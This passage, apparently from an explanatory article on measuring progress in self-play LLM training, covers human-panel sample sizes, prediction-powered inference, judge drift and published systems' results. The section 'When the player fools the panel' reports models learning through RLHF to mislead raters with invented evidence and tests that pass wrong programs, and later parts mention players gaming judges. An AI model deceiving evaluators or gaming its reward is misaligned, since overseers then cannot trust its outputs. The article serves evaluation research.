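| 55% | 784 |
| 53% | about 2,180 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of comparisons needed. At three minutes each, 784 comparisons take 39 hours and cost about $980 at $25 an hour, the rate Pan and colleagues paid.

Small gains take far fewer comparisons to detect after they have accumulated. If each of five successive players beats the one before it 53% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the last will beat the starting player about 65% of the time. A panel could detect that difference with about 92 comparisons, whereas testing a single step takes 2,180. When money is short, it makes sense to compare the last player with the starting player and skip the rounds in between.

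When three people judge the same pair of answers, their verdicts are not independent. If the verdicts correlate at 0.5, the formula given earlier for panels of model judges makes them equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones. Matching 784 independent comparisons then takes 523 pairs and about 1,570 verdicts. Unless prompts are scarce, the budget is better spent on more prompts with one rater each. The work should also be spread over many raters, since one person who likes long answers will favour them on every prompt.

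Careless raters also increase the number of comparisons needed. Suppose attentive readers would prefer the new player 55% of the time, but raters choose at random on 30% of pairs. The panel's win rate then falls to 53.5%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 784 to 1,600.

### When the player fools the panel

A large, attentive panel can still be wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with answer keys. The players either answered a two-option question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for their choice, or wrote a program. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train these players, which had about 7 billion parameters.

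For the reading task, the reward came either from a model that imitated people's evaluations of similar arguments or from a model trained on users' votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, any program that passed the two simplest unit tests earned a reward, because the raters tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know which version of the player had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

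| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False-positive rate | Share of all judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated evaluations | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The players' accuracy barely changed. On the reading task with imitated evaluations, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

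Wen and colleagues calculated false-positive rates only on questions the player got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes on the trained player's answers, so the effect wasn't limited to a few people. Players that trained on the answer keys became more accurate and misled people far less often.

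After training, the player invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. One passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before training, the player's attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its mistake was easy to find.

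The programming result is particularly relevant to self-play because the player never trained on human verdicts or on a model of them. Its reward had a weakness similar to people's, so it still learned to fool them. A player trained with a model judge that checks answers superficially could learn the same habits.

The models were small, and the raters worked under time limits and reported only how confident they were that each answer was correct. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or more expertise would have helped. More time probably would have helped on the reading task, since the answer key came from people who read without a time limit.

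A panel therefore needs its own accuracy check. Developers can include some of the current player's answers to questions with known solutions and record how often raters accept the wrong ones. Obvious mistakes planted by hand wouldn't be a good test, because the player's own mistakes may be much more persuasive. For essays, a few experts could spend an hour on each essay in a small sample, checking its sources and quotations, and developers could compare their verdicts with the panel's quicker ones.

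### Raters change their standards

People's standards can also change while they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for the output of a language model that picked out well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets. The practitioners chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and then saw how well the checks matched their marks.

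Many participants revised their criteria as they marked outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some added criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those that listed mostly proper nouns. One of the two also marked some outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

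This probably overstates the problem for a trained panel with a fixed rubric, since these participants were inventing their criteria as they went. But a rubric can't cover everything a player will write. If a later player starts ending every essay with a list of objections, raters will have to decide for themselves whether that is a strength.

A short pilot before the main study can settle some of these questions. Raters mark a varied sample that includes the latest answers, agree on changes to the rubric, and then mark the sample again. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people's criteria depend partly on the outputs they have seen.

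When judging has to continue over months, developers can use hidden repeats to measure how much the panel has changed. Suppose a spring panel gives the first player's answers an average of 6.0 out of 10, and an autumn panel gives the fifth player's answers 6.8. Developers mix into the autumn batch a selection of the first player's answers that also averaged 6.0 in spring, and the autumn panel gives them 6.5. Of the apparent 0.8 gain, 0.5 then comes from the panel and 0.3 from the player.

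Donoghue and Sgammato's warning about rescoring exam answers also applies to these repeats, so developers should choose them at random rather than for their high marks.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

A few hundred human verdicts leave a wide margin of error. A model judge can give thousands, but they may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. The judge compares every pair of answers, people label a random sample of the pairs, and the result is

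estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all pairs − judge's average on the sample)

The estimate is based on the human verdicts, and the judge only helps to correct for luck in which pairs people labelled. If the judge favours the player more often on the whole set than on the sample, the sample was probably a little unfavourable to the player. A judge that is too generous by the same amount everywhere does not bias the estimate, because the error cancels when its average on the sample is subtracted from its average on the whole set.

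The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the human average barely changes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) therefore describes poor predictions as reducing efficiency rather than validity.

In an invented example, a judge compares the latest player with the first on 5,000 prompts and prefers the latest in 62% of them. People label 300 of these pairs and prefer the latest player in 53%, while the judge prefers it in 61% of the same 300. The judge and the people agree on 80% of the pairs, which makes λ about 0.6. The estimate is 53 + 0.6 × (62 − 61) = 53.6%.

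| Evidence | Latest player's win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62.0% | ±1.3 points |
| People alone | 53.0% | ±5.6 points |
| Both combined | 53.6% | ±4.6 points |

The judge's result looks the most precise but is probably the furthest from what people think. The combined result is compatible with no gain.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the judge helps. If *n* is the number of human labels, *N* the number of judge verdicts and ρ the correlation between the two, then

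effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In the example ρ is also about 0.6, so 300 labels are worth about 455. When the contest is close to even, ρ is roughly twice the rate of agreement minus 1. With 10,000 judge verdicts available, this is how many human labels would replace the 784 needed to detect a 55% win rate:

| Judge agrees with people on | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| 68% of pairs | about 690 |
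| 80% | about 520 |
| 90% | about 300 |

The first row is realistic for everyday chatbot questions. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) measured a similar benefit on 16,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4o mini made the human labels as informative as a set 20% to 25% larger. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, or about 82% agreement in an even contest, but not when it is below 0.2, or about 72%. People often disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can predict a single person's verdict.

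The correction is needed even when a judge's agreement with people is high. Suppose people prefer two players equally and a judge agrees with them on 92% of pairs, but every disagreement favours the newer player. The judge then gives that player a 58% win rate. With 1,000 verdicts this is five standard errors above 50%, so an ordinary test would show strong evidence of a gain that people don't see.

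In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement on standard measures was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a less reliable judge adds noise that partly hides its bias.

The method requires people to label a random sample of pairs, not the ones that look interesting. Developers also can't adjust the judge's prompt after looking at the labelled pairs, because the judge would then fit those pairs better than the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition compared. Most versions also assume that earlier verdicts don't influence which pairs people label next, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents one that allows this influence.

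### New labels every round

A correction from one round can be badly wrong in the next. In the example, the judge was 8 points more generous than people on the labelled pairs. Suppose that after another round the judge prefers the newest player to the first in 72% of comparisons. Subtracting the old 8 points gives 64%, which looks like a large gain. But a new random sample might show that people still prefer the newest player in only 53% of comparisons, which would make the judge about 19 points too generous.

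The theory section's correction for error rates has the same weakness, because training changes how often the judge is wrong about the player's answers. Li points out that work on correcting model judges generally treats their errors as constant.

Boyeau and colleagues warn that their method loses its statistical guarantees when labelled and unlabelled items come from different populations. They offer a version for when the mix of items has shifted. This version could help if the new player mostly writes the kinds of answer people have already labelled, but in different proportions. It can't correct the judge's errors on a style that appears in none of the labelled answers.

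Collecting 300 new labels in each of ten rounds would require 3,000 in total. Labelling only the first, middle and last rounds would reduce the total to 900, but the judge's uncorrected scores for the other rounds would be weak evidence of when the player improved.

The correction aligns the judge with the panel, so it reproduces any mistakes the panel makes. If the player has learned to mislead hurried raters, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the corrected win rate will still be too high. Boyeau and colleagues suggest that the same method could combine crowd-sourced labels with expert ones. Quick raters would then replace the model judge, and a few experts with plenty of time would label a random sample of the same pairs.

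## What published self-play systems report, round by round

None of the papers below reports a full cross-scoring table or results from a large human panel. Each does report some results for which the judge, the tasks or the opponent stayed fixed across rounds, and these help show how much of a rising score came from improvement in the player.

### A longer answer and a more generous judge

Yuan and colleagues published results for their self-rewarding model before self-play (M1), after one round (M2), and after two rounds (M3).

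| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval, where the opponent and the outside judge stay the same, so neither can explain the rise. Answer length might explain it, because M3 wrote more than twice as much as M1 and model judges tend to favour long answers. The paper reports no length-controlled win rate. Accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell slightly, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to training prompts largely unrelated to such questions.

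The researchers also judged answers themselves on 50 prompts, with three votes for each pair and without knowing which version had written which answer. Later versions won by more against a baseline trained only on human-written answers. This supports a real gain, but 50 prompts are few, and a rater who expects later versions to write longer answers can partly guess which version wrote which.

The judge seems to have improved too. Its agreement with people on a fixed set of human-written answers rose by 3 points over two rounds, without any new examples of grading.

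Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, built a version of this loop that also trains the judge. They started from the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The judge graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the loop took the answer whose grades varied most, and the same model, acting as a "meta-judge", compared pairs of that answer's gradings and chose which was more accurate. Preference training then made gradings like the chosen one more likely. The first two rounds trained on both gradings and answers, and the last two on answers alone. To limit length, the loop mostly preferred the shortest of the answers that scored near the top.

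| | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 22.9% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| The same, without judge training | 22.9% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Average answer length | 1,899 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 62.8% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

After two rounds of judge training in this run, the judge's average score on one set of validation prompts had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, about two-thirds of the way from the original average to the maximum. The unchanged seed model wrote all the answers, so the rise came from drift in the judge, not improvement in the player. These scores would form the top row of the cross-scoring table, where successive judges score the old player.

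The meta-judge seems to have caused this. When two gradings gave an answer different scores, it preferred the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, so preference training mostly taught the judge to give higher scores. When the two scores were the same, the meta-judge picked whichever grading came first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. Its choices can't have depended much on which grading was more accurate.

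The judge also began to award scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions call for whole points. Wu and colleagues note that these fractions help separate good answers from slightly better ones. But the judge's agreement with people dipped, then peaked, and ended almost exactly where it had started. The test had only 190 prompts, so swings of a few points could be due to chance.

The player could improve under a lenient judge because the loop trains on pairs of answers, so uniform leniency cancels out. The judge's drift doesn't affect the win rate, which comes from a GPT-4 judge outside the loop. Answer length is unlikely to explain the improvement, since it hardly changed.

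The headline rise of 16.5 points overstates the effect of training the judge. Training on human-ranked examples had raised the win rate to 25.5% before self-play began. From there, the loop without judge training gained 10.0 points, and the full loop, which includes it, gained 14.0. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult prompts, the full loop finished at 29.1% and the simpler loop at 27.3%, but each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the simpler loop had been ahead a round earlier.

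So the judge drifted while the player apparently made a real gain, though only model judges measured it.

### Labels that do not come from the judge

The meta-judge had no source of information except the model's own opinions. Chu and colleagues tried to avoid this in J-Zero by training the judge on pairs whose order is supposed to follow from how the loop produced them:

1. The Solver and the Challenger both answer a task that the Challenger has set. The Solver's answer counts as better, because the Solver trains to answer tasks and the Challenger trains only to set them.
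2. The Challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt.

In each round, the judge trains for eight steps on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, starting from the previous round's judge. The judge is a separate reward model that was trained on other preference data before the loop began, so the "zero data" in the paper's title applies only to the loop.

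Chu and colleagues checked the labels with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which compared the answers in both orders. Its preference for the Solver's answers over the Challenger's fell from 87.9% to about 66%. It preferred the combined answers in only 21.1% of pairs in the first round, but in more than half from the fourth round on and eventually in 70% to 80%. Splitting up a task helps only if the Solver can answer the parts reliably.

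Since the judge trains on equal numbers of both, Claude agreed with about

(87.9 + 21.1) / 2 = 54.5%

of the first round's labels, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The share later rose to about 70%. The labels are therefore independent of the judge's opinion, as intended, but for several rounds many of them were probably wrong.

To see whether a changing judge helped the player, Chu and colleagues repeated the run with the judge frozen. The player was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the scores are averages over 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and three with open-ended tasks:

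| | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Co-trained judge, ten rounds | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With the judge frozen, the player scored 1.66 points lower on checkable tasks, where it still made 82% of the total gain, and 4.44 points lower on open-ended tasks, where it made 60%.

Chu and colleagues think the frozen-judge run levelled off after three rounds because the player had reached the limit of what that judge could distinguish. But the labels for combined answers also became more often right than wrong in the fourth round, so the co-trained judge may have pulled ahead then because its training data had improved, though both explanations could be true.

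The checkable benchmarks are the best evidence of a real gain, because a wrong answer to a competition problem is marked wrong however persuasive it is. The evidence from open-ended tasks is weaker, because Qwen3.6-27B judged two of the three comparisons with fixed opponents. It comes from the same developer as the player, so the two models may have similar biases.

A judge that trains on the latest player's answers could learn to favor that player's style. Chu and colleagues' results on RM-Bench, a fixed set of answer pairs, are evidence against this. The judge's accuracy on hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, rose from 85.1% to 89.9% over the run. Its accuracy on easy pairs, where the better answer is also more polished, fell from 97.4% to 96.7%. The judge seems to have come to give polish less weight. These pairs work like anchor items and share their usual limitation,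 which is that none of them came from the current player.

Co-training's advantage also appeared with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter judge, but it shrank to 0.56 points on checkable tasks and 2.75 on open-ended ones. The smaller judge produced better open-ended scores than the larger one, by 3.2 points when both were frozen. A smaller judge should have lowered scores, so a gain that large suggests that the 4.44 points could easily have been a few points higher or lower in another run.

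The gains were much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which improved by 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones, under the larger judge. Unlike the Qwen player, it had already been trained to follow instructions before self-play began. Ordinary instruction training might therefore have produced part of the Qwen player's gain too.

### A frozen judge and unfamiliar questions

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used a frozen judge from start to finish, which rules out drift. Their loop makes open-ended tasks easier to judge by giving the judge information that the player lacks:

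1. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it.
2. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the article and writes a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.
3. The Solver (the player) sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs.
4. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the share that the answer meets becomes the main part of the reward.

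The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver's average score is 0.5, so it learns to set tasks of medium difficulty. Both models train for 20 steps per round. To measure progress, Kwan and colleagues used different judges: GPT-5.4 mini for eight open-ended benchmarks and GPT-5 mini for seven sets of short factual questions.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
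| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual | 45.9 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, open-ended | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 54.0 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, open-ended | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, factual | 40.0 | 42.9 | 48.0 | 49.2 |

The factual questions matter more than their place in the paper suggests. On the open-ended benchmarks, a player could score well by learning a style that both the training judge and GPT-5.4 mini overrate. That style would help little on questions with one-line answers, yet all three players improved on these by at least 7.8 points without ever training on questions of this kind. A model marked the answers, so the test is not quite equivalent to a hidden answer key, but a short factual answer gives a player little room to persuade the marker.

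Some of the first-round improvement came from the players learning to use the search tool, so Kwan and colleagues start their analysis of the players' skills from round 1. From that point, Qwen2.5-7B still gained 3.9 points on open-ended tasks and 7.3 on factual questions.

Kwan and colleagues also tested searching separately from writing. They had the round-1 version of Qwen3-8B write answers using the evidence that the round-3 version had found. Its score on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several articles, rose from 60.9 to 64.5. The writer had not changed, so the player must have become better at finding information. This is stronger evidence than a higher average, because it identifies which ability improved and excludes changes in writing style.

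The scores inside the loop gave almost the opposite impression. Kwan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B once in the normal way and once with the Challenger frozen after the first round:

| | Average score in the loop by round 3 | Open-ended benchmarks, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger keeps training | 0.48 | 39.7 → 43.1 |
| Challenger frozen | 0.71 | 39.7 → 40.5 |

In the normal run, the tasks kept getting harder, so the loop's score fell slightly from 0.53 even though the player improved. A developer choosing between runs from the training logs alone would have picked the wrong one.

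In the run with the frozen Challenger, neither the judge nor the task-writer changed, so drift and easier tasks can't explain the score of 0.71. The player got better at earning high scores from this judge on these tasks, but little of that improvement carried over to the benchmarks. Kwan and colleagues say that the player had outgrown the tasks. It may have learned a narrow skill or begun to game the judge, and we can't tell which from the two averages.

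### Choosing which version to report

Chu and colleagues stop each training run when its average score on either the checkable or the open-ended benchmarks starts to fall, and keep the last version of the player saved before the drop. They then report that version's scores on the same benchmarks. Under a strict definition of a real gain, improvement on those benchmarks doesn't count, because they were used to select the player.

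This rule also makes every reported curve rise to its end, since the curve stops before the first drop. If a run has levelled off and its measured scores scatter at random around one value, the rule reports a score about 0.7 standard deviations too high on average, because it always picks a score that is followed by a lower one. If that standard deviation is one point, the error is about 0.7 points. That is far too small to explain J-Zero's gain of 9.5 points on checkable tasks, but it isn't negligible compared with the 1.66-point difference between the frozen and co-trained judges.

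In that comparison, the error probably favours the frozen judge, whose run had levelled off, while the co-trained run was still improving after ten rounds. Ten scores would land in rising order by chance only about once in 3.6 million attempts, so the improvement very likely lasted. The rule may have disadvantaged R-Zero and G-Zero more. The reported runs of these two rival systems end after the second round, and a chance dip in the third would have ended them even if they had been about to recover.

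Yuan and colleagues separated model selection from reporting more fully. They saved a version every 200 steps and used Claude 2 to compare it with the previous one on 253 validation prompts. For the published win rates, they used GPT-4 as the judge on other prompts. Selection could still affect those win rates through preferences that Claude 2 and GPT-4 share, but much less than if they had used the same test for both.

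Wu and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) in each of four rounds. They kept the versions from epochs 6, 4, 2 and 2, but give no rule for choosing them. They also tried four strengths of length control in the last round. They report answer lengths on AlpacaEval for all four but a win rate only for the strongest, which gave the shortest answers. The 39.4% win rate therefore comes from a setting they appear to have tuned on the benchmark's own prompts.

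Kwan and colleagues report the last version from each round. It may not be the best one, but they didn't need benchmark scores to choose it.

### Warning signs in the training logs

Outside tests cost money, so developers would like to detect trouble from numbers the loop already produces or could produce cheaply. The most obvious warning sign is a cluster of scores near the top of the scale. High scores could also mean that the answers have become very good, but Wu and colleagues could rule this out because the answers they scored came from the seed model.

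Bunched scores can be a problem even when they reflect the player's real ability. Wu and colleagues found that answers of slightly different quality often tied, and that further improvement became hard to detect as answers approached the maximum score.

Disagreement between successive judges is harder to interpret. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, studied self-rewarding loops with models of about 7 billion parameters, which they considered too weak to grade answers from a written prompt. They calculated the reward from the model's own probabilities instead:

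reward = log(current model's probability of the answer) − log(starting model's probability of the answer)

An answer scores highly if training has made the model much more likely to write it. For each prompt, the player wrote five answers, and both the current and the previous version of the model ranked them. These are the shares of answer pairs that both versions put in the same order, for Llama-3:

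| | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| M2 and M1 | 39% | 73% |
| M3 and M2 | 46% | 92% |

Successive judges in the ordinary loop agreed on less than 50% of pairs, the rate expected from two random rankings. Agreement was low from the start and rose slightly in the next round. The loop trains only on the best and worst of the five answers. Successive judges picked the same best and worst answers for 3% of prompts at first and 12% later, compared with 5% expected by chance.

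Some of this disagreement could be harmless. If five answers are about equally good, two sound judges may well rank them differently, and the order hardly matters. That would explain agreement near 50%, though not 39%. A new judge may also disagree with an old one because it no longer makes the old one's mistakes.

Wang, He and colleagues tested each version on five sets of questions with answer keys. With Llama-3, the model behind the agreement figures, ordinary self-rewarding hardly changed average accuracy, which went from 80.2% to 81.0% and then 80.7%. Accuracy collapsed with the older Llama-2, falling from 49.4% to 48.0% and then 40.1%. Low agreement therefore accompanied stable accuracy with Llama-3, and these figures can't show whether it would have predicted the collapse with Llama-2.

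Bad labels probably caused the collapse. When an outside reward model and the answer key supplied the rewards, Llama-2 rose to 59.4% under otherwise similar training.

CREAM uses the disagreement to adjust training. If two successive versions agree on 73% of pairs, the loop gives a weight of 0.73 to the preferences as the judge ranked them and 0.27 to the same preferences reversed, so the player learns less from doubtful labels. Accuracy rose to 83.4% with Llama-3 and 50.5% with Llama-2. But once a loop trains its model this way, high agreement is no longer independent evidence of a good judge, and successive versions can also agree because they share a mistake.

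Another possible alarm is a shrinking gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini scored both kinds of answer from an ordinary self-rewarding loop based on Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the gap shrank to about a ninth of its original size. This matters because direct preference optimization learns from the difference between the two answers. The size of each update depends on

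change that favours the preferred answer − change that favours the rejected answer

If the answers are nearly the same, so are the two changes. They cancel, and the player stops learning.

The gap between preferred and rejected answers can shrink because the player's worst answers have improved to match its best. The outside results fit this explanation fairly well. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 6.0% before self-play to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53.0% to 55.0%. The player was learning more slowly, but it had not got worse. A less welcome possibility is that the player was giving nearly the same answer every time. Looking at the outside scores of preferred and rejected answers separately would help show whether the gap closed because the preferred answers were getting worse, which would be a bad sign.

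Wang, Wang and colleagues restored the score gap between preferred and rejected answers. They took rejected answers from the original model when those scored lower, and preferred answers from a temporary, further-trained version of the player when those scored higher. The win rate reached 29.4% in two rounds. Because the method widens the gap by design, the gap's size is little help in judging whether the loop is working well.

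Growing answer length is the easiest sign to log, but it too can be harmless, because a longer answer may cover more of the question. In the same ordinary loop, the average answer grew from 1,324 to 1,882 characters. The raw win rate rose by 13.7 points and the length-controlled one by 11.2, so about four-fifths of the gain remained after correcting for length. The answers in Yuan and colleagues' system grew much more, but there is no length-controlled figure to show how much of their gain would remain.

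A change in length can also be the first sign of a collapse. Kwan and colleagues normally reduce the reward for very long answers, because their frozen judge tends to score them higher. When they removed this penalty for Qwen3-8B, the player's benchmark results stayed close to those of the normal run for two rounds, then fell to 32.8 in the third, below the 37.7 it had started with. The player had shortened its private reasoning to make room for a longer visible answer. Since the benchmark results showed little sign of this after two rounds, it is worth logging the length of both the reasoning and the answer.
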